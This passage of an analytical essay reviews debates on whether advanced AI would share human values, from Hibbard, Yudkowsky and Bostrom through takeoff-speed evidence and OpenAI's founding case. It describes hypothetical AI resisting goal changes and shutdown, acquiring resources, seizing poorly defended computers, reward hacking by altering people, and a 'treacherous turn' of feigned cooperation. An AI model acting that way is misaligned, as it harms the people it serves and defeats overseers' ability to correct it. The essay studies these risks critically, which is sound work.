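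On 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer better than any human, and that it would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley for a person. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) argues more sharply that Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI brilliant enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

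Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's email the next day. He wrote that a superintelligence would know its makers had not meant smiley faces, but that nobody gives it the code and asks whether the code is right, because "The AI *is* the code." He argued that early on, the AI cannot make molecular smileys in any quantity, so its trainers cannot mark them as wrong. By the time it can make them, the trainers' frowns count for very little against the vast number of tiny smiles.

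Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the charge of contradiction. Hibbard's original plan keeps understanding and reward in separate pieces of software, as Moravec's household robot did. The recognizer that supplies the reward learns early and then stays fixed, while the rest of the machine keeps getting smarter. The machine could therefore understand that a smiley is not a person and still take its reward from a recognizer that cannot distinguish them.

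Hibbard had already changed this part of the plan in a 2004 paper, where he proposed recognizers that keep learning and are corrected by the agreement of the people they currently recognize as human. The recognizer can learn to reject smileys if those people object to them. Yudkowsky said he saw no relevant difference between the two designs. That seems too quick, because the later design allows for correction, though only while people can notice a mistake and the machine has not learned to win their agreement by other means.

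Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about who had to prove what. Yudkowsky said the fault was general to machines that learn from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm without it. Hibbard replied on 7 June that Yudkowsky had given only particular examples, such as primitive networks, and had not demonstrated a general problem. Neither could test his claim, because nobody had a superintelligence. The smiley faces are a guess about one possible error, and even in 2006 a decent recognizer could tell a smiley from a face. But two rules can agree on every example a trainer supplies and still disagree about a case the trainer never thought of, and that point is more durable than the smiley example.

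Six years later Hibbard gave up the proposal for another reason. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits that an AI with these values would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. A better recognizer would not help, because the modified people really would be satisfied. He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong but now called it moot. Chalmers had described the same danger in 2010, as an outcome in which a superintelligence ensures that our values are fulfilled "by changing our values".

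So upbringing has the same weakness as the market. A machine can satisfy its trainers, like its customers, without wanting what they want.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's paper named the general principle the orthogonality thesis and stated it carefully: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom explains that, in principle, an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. His examples are superintelligences whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi indefinitely, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

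He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. This definition makes the thesis hard to deny, because a good planner can plan for almost any goal. He includes "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and we can't say a system has a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions. A mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent and can alter itself will probably not stay intelligent for long.

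David Hume thought someone could understand morality fully and remain unmoved by it, because he held that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom says that the thesis draws support from Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate the people who hold them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

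Bostrom makes the same point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit argued that this is irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be a superb planner, and superb planning is all Bostrom means by intelligence. His thesis therefore doesn't rule out that a perfectly rational being would be good.

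The thesis concerns what is logically possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence some particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings.

The orthogonality thesis rules out inferring that a machine will share people's values because it is very intelligent or knows a lot about them. But Kurzweil seldom argued from intelligence alone. His main argument was that people would merge with the machines, which the thesis does not address.

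### Why different goals can lead to similar conduct

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system that pursues goals would tend to study its own workings and improve itself, then make its goals more precise by turning them into a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome. Omohundro also expected such systems to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

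Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill out a tax return, but many people with quite different aims do it because the alternative is worse for all of them.

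Survival is an example. The machine that calculates pi need not have survival as a goal, but it will find no more digits if somebody switches it off. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since it will stop working on pi if that goal changes. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or change bodies as long as some later version pursues the same goal.

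Instrumental convergence is a stronger objection to the integration argument than orthogonality, because it weakens the evidence on which society would accept each step of integration. Under Bostrom's thesis, machines with a wide range of goals would have a reason to behave well only while they needed approval, and the market would not catch such machines. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

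Having many makers also offers less protection than it seems to. A hundred companies might produce a hundred machines with different final goals, but if Bostrom is right, many of them would still try to acquire the same land, energy and computers. Building AI into the infrastructure would give them some of these resources from the start.

Bostrom allows several exceptions to the claim that agents will guard their goals, and one of them helps the case for inherited values. An agent that nobody trusts misses good bargains, so it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Moravec had expected his spacefaring machines to value a reputation for honesty. Valuing honesty for its own sake would be more reliable, because it gives the agent a reason to stay honest even when no one is watching. This works only if the partners can read the agent's goals and the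 agent has a use for partners.

### From possible to likely

People on both sides of this debate tend to conflate three claims: that a superintelligence with alien goals is possible, that people will probably build one unless they take special care, and that a particular way of building AI, such as Hibbard's, would produce one. The orthogonality thesis supports only the first.

Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat possible outcomes as likely ones. Classical thermodynamics, he notes, allows your head to reassemble itself spontaneously into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about that. Yudkowsky's colleagues often said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel grants that this may be true, but writes that an artificial mind "engineered and taught by humans is not random", and neither are its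 descendants.

He is right that counting possible minds cannot show how likely AI is to have human values. Most aeroplanes fly, even though most possible arrangements of metal and fuel would not, because engineers aim at flight and learn from crashes. To show that AI without human values is likely and not just possible, a critic has to explain why its builders would aim badly or be unable to learn from their failures.

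Bostrom and Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a bad outcome are separate from orthogonality. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human values. The fragility of human values implies that getting them almost right may not be enough. And if a capable machine protects its goals, its makers may not get a chance to correct them. Together these claims would make a bad outcome likely, but each is about engineering and could turn out to be false. The claim about simple goals is convincing if a programmer writes the goal by hand, but much less so if the machine acquires its goals in some other way.

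Goertzel thinks the electrodes and frozen smiles refute simplistic designs in which programmers write down a goal for the machine to maximize. He suggests that a machine might instead absorb people's values by engaging with them, without anyone having to write those values down. He concedes that it could still learn the wrong lessons or turn on its teachers. To show that it would, a critic would have to describe how such a machine learns, from what examples, and what it does when its circumstances change. Yudkowsky tried to do this for Hibbard's design. Even if he succeeded, that would not show that every other design fails. Goertzel's chicken, in turn, does not show that a particular design is safe.

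Goertzel also attacks instrumental convergence. He says nobody knows whether a "wide range" of goals means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. Expecting superintelligences to want survival and resources reminds him of a dog that expects all future super-dogs to want sex, meat and running around in fields. He also argues that if powerful AIs did compete, the winners might be those that didn't care about preserving themselves or their goals, because they would be free to build successors quite unlike themselves.

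That last argument weakens the integration argument. If competition favours machines that let go of their goals, it will also favour machines that let go of human values. Goertzel accepts this when he lists the main tenets of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He tends to agree that a machine which starts with human-friendly goals and freely modifies itself will most likely end up pursuing different ones, and he partly agrees that its new goals will have little in common with human values. He disagrees that this would probably mean the end of the human race, since very advanced machines might go elsewhere and leave us alone. His optimism about human survival doesn't require machines to have human values.

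He admits that his estimate of the danger is subjective, and says that Bostrom's is too. He also suggests experiments on weaker AIs to test when treacherous turns happen and whether the relationship between a machine and its creators makes them less likely. Such experiments seem a better way forward than more argument. Until someone does them, our ignorance about which minds people will build is a reason to doubt both confident optimism and confident predictions of doom.

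### Whether cleverer machines would be better ones

Intelligence may still lead to goodness in a way that Bostrom's definition leaves out. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall argues that machines stand a very good chance of becoming "better moral creatures than we are". He says humans have hardly changed genetically in forty thousand years but have gone from constant tribal war to living at peace in societies the size of a continent. He thinks their ideas improved mostly because they got smarter.

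Hall concludes that honesty pays in the long run and that smarter beings are more likely to realize it, and he offers some evidence. He cites a strong negative correlation between crime and IQ among humans. He also cites World Bank estimates from 2006, which put total wealth per person at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. In the high-income countries, natural resources made up 2 per cent of this wealth. About four fifths was intangible, split roughly equally between people's skills and institutions such as the rule of law.

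Another advantage of machines is that they need not inherit sexual jealousy, or the deference to authority that led people in Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments to give strangers what they believed were painful electric shocks. Machines could also live indefinitely, which would give them a reason to avoid fraud, since they could not expect to die before it was discovered.

The evidence is limited because it comes from human beings, who share most of their emotional makeup and live among others of roughly equal strength. A clever person may avoid crime because prison would wreck his plans, but that reason applies only to a being that someone can imprison. Hall acknowledges that differences in ability could be much larger among AIs than among people, which could remove the pressure to return favours.

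Hall answers with an example from economics. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Both of you gain, even though you make both goods faster than Joe. He infers that trading with us will still be worthwhile for machines that are far more productive than we are.

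The arithmetic is correct, but it only compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone. You might do better by taking over Joe's workshop and running it yourself. Hall gives a reason for this when he says that any goal implies a kind of self-interest, because two agents with different goals will each do better if they control a resource themselves.

Hall does not expect AIs to become virtuous on their own. He predicts that corporate AIs will be aggressive and selfish, and says that armies detest the idea of a machine that questions its orders on moral grounds. He thinks someone will almost certainly build a "superhuman psychopath", an AI without a conscience, probably within two decades. He advises giving machines traits from the start that they would want to keep as they improved themselves, such as an understanding of economics and the ability to prove themselves trustworthy. He includes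 enlightened self-interest because a community can reward or punish a creature that has it. Hibbard, by contrast, had wanted machines to have no interests of their own, for fear that those would conflict with ours.

Chalmers gives the philosophical version of Hall's hope. Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality grows with intelligence, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality, and superintelligent machines would presumably be benign. Chalmers notes that this could fail because intelligence might grow without rationality, or because Kant might have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality. He sympathizes more with Hume but says he cannot be certain.

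Either way, such moral machines would not carry on human values. Chalmers notes that on a Kantian view, people would find it harder to constrain the values of later systems, since a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. Hall worries that the machines might refuse to deal with us because we would be the least honest and most selfish thinkers around, and says we would deserve it.

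### Starting from a human mind

The critics concede most to the integration argument on AI that extends or copies human minds, the case Kurzweil relied on most. Chalmers distinguishes this kind of AI from AI that engineers design from scratch, and expects it to have the same basic values as the people it came from, with some differences due to circumstances. For instance, copied minds that value self-preservation might care more about other copies than about biological people. Such minds would also inherit human faults, but at least we understand those faults well. Bostrom agrees that a detailed copy of a person might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent, but he warns that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

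Neither Chalmers nor Hibbard thinks this makes designed machines safe. Chalmers finds it entirely possible that researchers will create AI first without copying anybody's brain, and thinks it unrealistic to expect that anyone could deter them. Hibbard, in his 2001 column, considered even a faithful copy dangerous. Humans are selfish and do not love all other humans, he wrote, so people who moved into machine brains would leave everyone else at their mercy. He wanted society to allow this only if the new brains had a hard-wired love of everybody, which would gradually train the selfishness out of them.

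*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, divides proposals for dealing with the risk into measures for society, external constraints on machines, and safer internal designs. It puts Kurzweil's advice to foster good values in society in the first group, as a way of integrating AI with society. A more tolerant society may well produce engineers who want to build tolerant machines, but wanting to build them is not enough. Hibbard wanted machines to love every human being and published his plan where anyone could criticize it, yet by his own account he did not see until 2012 that his machines would have altered people to make them easier to please.

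## Whether superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, 2008 to 2026

Hibbard took eleven years to find the fault in his plan, but the delay did no harm because nobody had built the machines. Under the integration argument, society would have to find such faults in machines that people already depend on, and fix them while it still could.

Society needs time to correct a bad machine, because people have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what it is, and then change a product or a law. If the machines go through several generations in the meantime, the fix will apply to a model nobody uses any more. Customers also can't reject a bad machine unless someone sells a better one. A government can switch a machine off only if the machine cannot prevent this. If one system became stronger than all the others together, nobody could select against it, whatever its values.

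A takeoff could be slow or dispersed without being both. A dozen companies might all reach superintelligence within a month, too fast for any parliament to react, or one government might get there alone over thirty years. The integration argument requires both conditions. Even then, the machines might lack human values, since being intelligent does not give a system any particular goals.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

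Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about the takeoff in blog posts in late 2008. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means an AI improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools so good that it will keep the main improvements to itself and go on improving them until it can enter and dominate most industries. Some tools help people improve other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves together in a rapid burst, but these bursts usually end soon. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had greatly changed the world economy's growth rate for long. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

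The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century before almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team broke up, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

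Hanson then listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller when competitors buy parts from one another, because a winner's gains then also go to its suppliers, and when they share standards and can learn what their rivals are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any others on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily, according to Hanson, and he thought this boded well for the future.

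Yudkowsky extended a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky accepted the conditions on Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that builds on itself explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He titled a later post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A better text editor helps a programmer write the next editor a little faster, but the programmer's brain stays the same. An AI that discovers a better way to learn can use the discovery to improve itself, then look for the next one with a better mind. He also pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the Internet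 and keep other AIs from using them, whereas many people can use a good design at once.

Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Neither man had much evidence beyond three bursts of growth and Engelbart's experience, and Engelbart's team tested only what happens when people improve their tools but not themselves. Human intelligence did outrun all rivals, but chimpanzees had no way to copy the human brain, whereas a company can copy a rival's method once it learns how it works. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the most important improvements would leak out of the project that made them before it had pulled far ahead.

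Yudkowsky added that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it had friendly goals. On his view, after a fast takeoff in one place, the outcome would depend entirely on a single machine's goals, and society would not get repeated chances to shape them. Society would keep those chances on Hanson's view, but he did not conclude from this that the machines would share human values.

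### Law in place of shared values

Hanson thought people could live well among machines whose values they did not share. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing an age of vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the inhabitants to respect property rights. Hanson wrote that if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

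This gives the integration argument a more modest conclusion. It requires only that the machines need a law among themselves and have some reason to apply it to people. For example, a machine that robbed human pensioners might make other machines worry about their own property. Nobody has to decide which human values the machines should inherit, a question that Minsky and Kurzweil had both left open. But this version depends even more heavily on a dispersed takeoff than Kurzweil's does, because a machine without equals would have no other machines it needed to keep the peace with.

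The difficulty with "the same law" is that it can treat people unequally, as in slave-owning societies, which enforced property rights strictly among the owners but treated slaves as property. Hanson's comparison with retired people also overstates how safe humans would be, because retired people's neighbours expect to grow old and want the rules to protect them when they do, whereas robots would have no such expectation. Moravec had dealt with this by letting humans keep the vote, which works only while the machines respect the result. If the machines kept the law even when they could break it without consequences, they would be acting on a value. Hanson's proposal therefore probably still needs one shared value, though it needs fewer than Kurzweil's.

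### What a lead is worth

Whether other developers can hold a leader in check depends on how much more capable the leader is. That gap depends on both the lead in days and the speed of progress. If capability doubles every *d* days and one developer is *L* days ahead of another on the same path, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

Models have lately spent a median of about seven weeks (49 days) at the top of an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months (about 213 days) since 2023. Recent estimates suggest that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every four months (122 days).

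| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a 49-day lead | Ratio with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 30 days | 3.1 | about 140 |
| 7 days | 128 | more than a billion |

At the present rate of progress, a developer seven weeks behind the leader has three quarters of the leader's capability and can plausibly act as a check on it. If capability doubled every week instead, the same seven-week lag would leave the follower with less than one per cent of the leader's capability, so a race that looks close today could stop being close.

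These ratios compare task lengths, and an AI that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as powerful. Even a ratio of 128 might be useless in some contests, though it could be decisive in others.

The calculation also holds the lag fixed while everything else speeds up. If AI sped up the followers' work as much as the leader's, a lag of 49 days would shrink to under three days as the doubling time fell from 122 days to seven, and the ratio would stay at 1.3. That would support Hanson's case. But faster research would not by itself speed up every part of catching up. A follower would still have to build data centres, obtain chips and find out what the leader knows.

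### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch's index combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

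The leading companies are also close by other measures. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, on a rating scale borrowed from chess (Stanford HAI, 2026). With a gap that small, voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53 per cent of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in sixth place, would win nearly 40 per cent of votes against the leader.

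So far, no company has gained a large lead, which is better evidence for Hanson than anything he had in 2008. Several companies have reached the same level within weeks or months of each other, despite any secrets they keep.

But frontier development is less dispersed than the 17 changes suggest. The seven-week figure is for models, not companies, and a company's new model can replace its own previous leader. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after OpenAI's o3. Every model to reach the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Hanson's large community of builders and users has turned out to be a handful of companies in one country, with open models about four months behind.

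The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Hanson's UberTool was dangerous because it kept its best tools for its own use, and an AI company could do the same while selling an older model that was only just ahead of its rivals' models. Rapid changes at the top of a public ranking would not reveal this.

### How fast progress has been

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed how long they took to do the tasks. Speeding up one tool for testing financial trades, for example, took a person about eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could complete tasks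 that take a person around three hours.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

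Progress at this rate is gradual in that each model is only somewhat better than the one before, but it is fast for a legislature. With a doubling every 122 days, the time horizon would double twelve times between one American presidential election and the next. An AI that could do an hour's work at the first election could do about two years' work at the second. Kurzweil's steps may each be small and still come too fast for society to judge one by one.

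METR also warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A sudden acceleration among the best models might therefore not show up in the results. METR's tasks are also mostly well-defined software work, and a long time horizon on those does not measure how well a model would run a company or persuade a voter.

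Epoch's index does not have this ceiling yet. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Since September 2024 the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. The record therefore contains one clear acceleration, and the index shows no sign that progress keeps getting faster. Progress is still rapid, however. At this rate, a seven-week lead amounts to about two points, roughly twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

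### AI systems that do AI research

Yudkowsky's loop requires AI systems to improve AI systems, and by 2026 they were doing much of that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research its model Claude carries out. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it at level 5.

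A rise that steep in six months is hard to reconcile with slow integration, but the number is easy to misread. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects to measures of this kind because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude makes it easy to run small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude's share of the work rises much more than the pace of progress.

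The pace had risen less. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). One reason is that speeding up part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). If review takes a fifth of a project's time, even instant coding can make the project at most five times faster.

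The most recent evidence comes from METR, an outside evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. Globaia gives the main figures. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

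Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The company evidently believes that it knows things its rivals do not and can keep them from leaking. If it is right, Hanson's main reason for expecting small leads is weaker inside AI companies than it was for farming and industry. The redactions also leave society with less evidence for deciding whether to accept the next step.

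### Whether the loop could run away

The absence of full automation is not much reassurance, because research could speed up substantially before AI took over all of it. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. How strongly each improvement helps produce the next matters more than whether AI does all the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback has to be. They ask when progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. In their simplest calibration, progress accelerates by itself if

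(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

Each of the three is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by one per cent. The researchers set the first at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability as the exponential of Epoch's index. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

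To see how close the companies are to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point if the gain is spread evenly. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on this estimate the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

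But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and the researchers believe the feedback is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback differently, finds that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that fast progress can occur without self-amplification. In that model, neither the straight line on Epoch's index nor the doubling of Anthropic's pace shows whether the feedback at these companies has become self-amplifying.

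A burst could also end, as Hanson said most bursts do. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and better algorithms may help only in ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to advance rapidly first in fields where a machine can check its own answers, such as software and mathematics, than in every field at once.

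That would still be a problem for the integration argument, since AI is software. Cunningham and colleagues warn that under self-sustaining acceleration, fairly small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to very large differences in power, and that regulators and democratic procedures might lag behind.

They also expect politics to slow things down. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This shows that people can still refuse a step in AI development, as Kurzweil's argument requires. However, they were refusing a building near their homes and had no say in what values the machines inside would have.

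## Openness and decentralization as safeguards, 2014 to 2026

In December 2014 Kurzweil responded in Time to new warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He wrote that films usually show one or two groups fighting for control of "the AI", or the AI fighting everybody. He thought real AI was different because it was already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands". He said a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the American president had twenty years earlier.

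In 2005 Kurzweil had relied mainly on people merging with machines. Kekich (2015), in *AI Will Solve Aging*, instead quotes him as expecting AI to be beneficial mainly because it will be "decentralized and widely distributed as it is today". This argument doesn't require waiting for brain implants, but without the merger Kurzweil could no longer say that AI would have our values because it would be us.

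He accepted that groups of people enhanced by AI would still come into conflict. But he took comfort from the psychologist Steven Pinker's figures, according to which the rate of death in war is hundreds of times lower than six centuries ago and murder is tens of times rarer. Like his earlier example of the fax machines in the Soviet coup, these figures are about people using tools, so they have no bearing on AI that has its own goals.

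Kurzweil also wanted developers to define each AI program's mission clearly and to build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use. His own 2005 principle implied that such safeguards could keep out the wrong users but could not contain a machine more intelligent than its makers. His model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining genetic material from different sources. He said there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. He thought the most important step was to work on "our human governance and social institutions".

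Asilomar is an awkward precedent for decentralized AI. Scientists could agree on guidelines there because the attendees could represent most of the people doing the work, but a billion phone owners cannot hold such a meeting. If only a few organizations make AI, they can agree on limits more easily, but then its development is not decentralized.

### OpenAI's founding case

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages and others that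 a later lawsuit made public.

In the same email, Altman suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, govern the project. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and when it wasn't obvious how, "the 5 of us would decide". The plan would therefore have left a very small group to decide the purpose of an AI that many people used.

The laboratory became OpenAI, a non-profit with a billion dollars in pledges. In its founding statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. It also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the sentence about distribution with a qualification,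 "as is possible safely", that is missing from the version now on OpenAI's website.

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether their work would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used it. Altman replied that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

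This argument is simpler than Kurzweil's. An AI that extends a person's will does not need good values of its own, because it gets them from its user. The argument works if AI systems reliably do what their users want and if decent people control most of the computing power. Altman defended the second condition but assumed the first.

The founders were also less committed to openness in private than their public statements suggested. In November 2015 Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The following March another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in a draft answer to a magazine's fact checker that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

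### Sharing a system that nobody can control

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) objected with a story in *Should AI Be Open?* In the story, some farsighted people in the 1920s worry that one nation will corner the world's uranium and rule with the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but a mistake in building it destroys half the planet. They mail the instructions to every household. This prevents the monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

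Alexander then described a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test her system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral therefore wins any fair race, and the only hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give her a lead. If she publishes what she has learned while she is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on, so openness lets the least careful developer decide when AI is launched.

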